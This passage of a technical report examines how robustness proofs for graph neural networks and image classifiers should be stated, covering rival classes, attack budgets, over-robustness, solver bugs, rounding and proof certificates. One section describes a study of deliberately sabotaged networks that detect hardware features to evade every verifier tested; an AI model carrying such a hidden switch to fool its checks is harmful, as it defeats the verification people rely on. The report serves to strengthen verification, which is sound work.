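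A short list of fragile edges can still be the right one if it matches what an attacker can do. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that certified methods cover only restricted attacks and modest budgets, but also that real adversaries may not be free to change any edge they like. In the Amazon graph, for example, an edge joins two accounts that reviewed the same product. A fraudster can add edges by writing reviews, but one review of a popular product adds many edges, so a budget of one edge doesn't cover even that single review.

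### What to state in the claim

| Item | In the Cora example |
|---|---|
| Rivals | All six other classes |
| Instances and total | 2,126 of all 2,708 papers, including those used for training |
| Permitted changes | Deletion of any one citation |
| Network | Four layers, sum aggregation |
| Verifier and timeouts | RobLight, five minutes per paper, no timeouts |

The list includes the aggregation function because each function needs its own trained network, and a proof for one network establishes nothing about another. It includes timeouts because without them a reader can't tell whether the remaining papers are vulnerable or undecided. In this case, RobLight found an attack on each of the other 582 papers.

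If the claim is about correct answers, it also needs the number of proved papers that the network classifies correctly.

### When leaving out rivals is sound

The best argument for a weak property is that some mistakes do no harm. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the user define groups of classes that the network may confuse with each other. Its property, affinity robustness, requires that the network's top few classes all belong to one group and that no permitted change lets any other class overtake one of them. In this report's terms, the predicted class is weakly robust against every rival outside the group.

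They tried this on EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images in ten classes of land use. Many images show a road through a field or next to a river, so more than one label is reasonable. A network trained for ordinary robustness, which declines to answer when it has no certificate, declined 39% of the highway images. Leino and Fredrikson then allowed confusion with "highway" and "river". The share of images with both a right answer and a certificate rose from 74.9% to 79.8%, and allowing confusion between two kinds of cropland as well raised it to 81.9%. (Part of the gain is automatic, because the relaxed property also counts an image as right if the correct label is anywhere in the certified group.)

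This weakens the requirement much less than testing only one other class would. If the network labels an image "forest", the proof must still rule out a switch to seven of the nine other classes, while the next-number rule would test only one.

An appendix to *Relaxing Local Robustness* applies the idea to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system that gives one of five pieces of advice, from "hard left" through "clear of conflict" to "hard right". The network is allowed to confuse neighbouring advice but nothing further apart. The real data are not public, so Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with a published network. Their own network gave a correct, certified answer on 74.9% of these inputs and rejected 19.5%.

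If the five pieces of advice are numbered from left to right, the next-number rule does almost the reverse of what Leino and Fredrikson do. For four of the five, it tests only for confusion with the neighbour on the right, which they tolerate. It would not test "left" against "hard right", so a verifier could prove the weak property for every input labelled "left" while an attacker could still turn the aircraft the wrong way.

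Deliberately restricting the rivals also has a weakness, because the proof can't show that the tolerated mistakes are harmless. The ACAS Xu groups allow an attacker to change "left" into "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft should fly straight on. Aviation engineers have to decide whether that is acceptable. Similarly, confusing a river with a highway may not matter for a survey of farmland, but it would for a road map.

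A weak property is good evidence if someone can explain, before running the verifier, why confusion with the other classes doesn't matter. If the tool supports only one rival class, that is a reason to use the weak property in a benchmark, but not in a safety claim. Running time isn't much of a reason either, because the general property usually takes little extra time to verify on the node datasets.

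### Usernames and molecules

Liu and colleagues' username test, which flipped 29.1% of the predictions on Amazon accounts, shows how a proof can match a realistic attack. The only classes are fraudulent and honest, so weak and general robustness are the same. Changing the length of a username doesn't change whether the account is honest, so each flip is a real error.

The 29.1% is not an estimate for Amazon accounts in general, and the usual sampling error of about three points doesn't apply to it, because of how Liu and colleagues chose their 1,000 accounts. They drew only from accounts that the network classified correctly and that had between 2 and 200 accounts within three steps. They also balanced the two classes as far as they could, although fraud is much rarer than honest use.

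It also combines two kinds of flip. In one, a fraudulent account passes as honest, which benefits the fraudster. In the other, the network flags an honest account, which is a nuisance and might matter to a rival seller. A safety claim about missed fraud should count only the accounts that the network first labels fraudulent. It should also specify whose usernames can change, because the encoding gives every account within reach its own range, but a lone fraudster controls only a few of those accounts.

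The network that looks for fraudulent reviews on Yelp had a worse weakness than usernames. Changing any one of 13 of the 32 attributes was enough to flip its classification of half of the nodes tested.

The MUTAG study, in which the network predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, is harder to interpret. With one edge added or deleted, the mean network predicted wrongly in 12.7% of cases. But an arbitrary edge change can easily produce a structure that breaks the rules of chemistry, and a molecule that can't exist has no correct label to check the prediction against.

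If the perturbation space includes impossible molecules, a "robust" verdict still holds for all the possible ones. A "not robust" verdict may be irrelevant, because the counterexample may be an invalid molecule that a simple check could reject before it reaches the network. The verdict then leaves open whether a valid attack exists. One remedy is to add chemical rules to the verification problem. For example, a cap on bonds per atom is a linear constraint on the edge variables, so a mixed-integer solver could use it to rule out many of the invalid molecules.

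### Should the changed input keep its label?

Sometimes the altered input is valid but belongs to a different class. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found on images. In one, a person could also read the altered handwritten 0 as a 6, which was the network's answer. The researchers call this a false positive because the verifier reports an error where the network has made a reasonable choice.

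The paper uses a panel of other networks to find these automatically, nine for handwritten digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A label counted as reasonable if about 30% of the panel produced it. The paper reports false-positive rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but these match the published counts only for the first network in each set of results. Across all the networks in the results, the counts give 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for photographs.

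Afzal and colleagues then checked the images for the first digit network by eye. Of the 48 counterexamples that the panel had excused, 13 were real errors, and of the 647 that it had counted as errors, 44 were excusable. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't fit its own figure of 88.63% for real errors.)

They also changed the verifier's task to finding an altered image on which some class outside the panel's list scored at least as high as every class on the list. This again deliberately restricts the rival classes, this time separately for each image. For the first digit network, the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307 out of 993 at the smaller of two perturbation sizes. However, the panel may make the same mistake as the network, as it did in those 13 cases, and the verifier then no longer checks for a real error.

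Nobody can check a citation graph by eye in this way. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* uses synthetic graphs that allow an exact check. They have two classes and about as many edges per node as Cora. The table shows how often a node's most likely class changes when an attacker connects the node to members of the other class.

| Edges added | Attributes weakly informative | Attributes highly informative |
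|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% |

In the first column of percentages, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time using attributes alone and 91.7% using both attributes and edges. In the second column, the figures are 92.6% and 97.4%. The more a node's class depends on its edges, the fewer edge changes it takes to change its correct class.

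A robustness proof can therefore guarantee that a network makes errors. Suppose a network classifies every node correctly in the graphs of the first column, and a verifier proves all of them robust to three added edges. The proof then guarantees that the network is wrong on about 47% of the altered graphs in this test.

Real networks behave like this to some extent. With an attack budget equal to the node's number of edges, 30.3% of the robustness measured for a standard graph network was over-robustness, meaning stability after the right answer had changed. This was with a deliberately weak attack and attributes that carried little information. Under a stronger attack, Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Under the weak attack, combining the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges, lowered the share to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

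This problem may affect comparisons between networks less than it affects the absolute figures. In the same experiments, the networks ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the ranking accounted for over-robustness. An exact verifier finds an attack whenever one exists, so rankings based on it are probably reliable in this respect too. A claim about a single network should at least give the budget relative to the number of edges at each node. On Cora, for example, ten deletions can remove every neighbour of most papers.

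### From the proof to the running system

Even a well-worded claim depends on software that can be wrong. In an appendix, Hojny and colleagues attribute contradictions between their two solvers, Gurobi and SCIP, on some instances to a bug in Gurobi. Gurobi had classified several problems as infeasible, meaning that no values satisfied the constraints, although SCIP had found some. Hojny and colleagues reported the bug and Gurobi's developers fixed it, but there was no time to repeat the experiments. To avoid the bug, Hojny and colleagues instead loosened one constraint by 10⁻¹¹. Gurobi then often returned solutions that broke other constraints by more than the permitted 10⁻⁶.

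In their formulation, "infeasible" is an obvious error, because the unchanged graph always satisfies the constraints. In GNNev's formulation, it is the normal way to report that a node is robust. The same bug there would look exactly like a proof. (GNNev uses a later version of Gurobi.)

Rounding in the network itself is a separate problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes the theoretical network, which calculates with exact numbers, from the one that runs on a computer. The two can differ even on a plain sum, which is what sum aggregation computes. Suppose three neighbours have the values 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding them in that order gives 0, because the computer can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Parallel hardware may add in a different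 order on each run, so the result can change between runs.

The paper proves that a verifier can bound a network's theoretical output correctly and still miss values that the network produces when it runs. It then turns this into an attack, with networks built to detect features of the machine, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers, and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly.

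Those networks were sabotaged, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch. A verifier can allow for ordinary rounding by proving that the margin stays above a small positive number instead of zero. Murray's stricter test calculates how large an allowance is enough for layered networks. No fixed allowance protects against a hidden switch, because the switch can change the output by any amount. A claim about a network from an untrusted supplier therefore has to cover the hardware and software it runs on.

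Rounding also led the 2026 verification competition to tighten its rules on counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, the altered input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. Only the output still has a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. A tool keeps its points even if its counterexample relies on that tolerance.

These checks apply only to "not robust" verdicts. When tools return different verdicts, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the competition accepts the proof of robustness without checking it. If every tool wrongly returned "robust" for an instance, the competition could not detect the error.

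### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate would close part of this gap. It is a record of the reasoning behind a "robust" verdict, detailed enough for a small, separate program to check. The user then has to trust the checker but not the solver.

In the three-neighbour example, A's margin over B is 3 + 8a₁ + 6a₂ − 2a₃. A certificate for weak robustness against B can consist of three multipliers: 8 for the constraint a₁ ≥ 0, 6 for a₂ ≥ 0 and 2 for a₃ ≤ 1. Multiplying each constraint by its number and adding them up gives

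8a₁ + 6a₂ − 2a₃ ≥ −2,

so the margin is at least 1, whatever the attacker deletes. The checker only has to multiply and add, and it can do so with exact fractions. If the solver had to branch, the certificate needs a list like this for every branch, which can make it very long.

Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage of mixed-integer programming and point out that RobLight can't generate such certificates. It might not be hard to add something similar. RobLight could save its search tree, and a checker could confirm that the branches cover every permitted graph and recalculate the bounds at the end of each branch.

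Another approach is to prove once and for all that the certifying method is correct. Murray did this for the stricter test with about 9,000 lines of code for Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes a standard model of rounding and excludes activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose own calculation involves rounding. The certifier is a Python program, which Murray checked by hand against the theory.

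Neither approach protects against a wrong description of the network. A solver could run without error on the faulty constraint for max aggregation printed in GNNev, and a checker could confirm every step, but an attack could still work on the real network.
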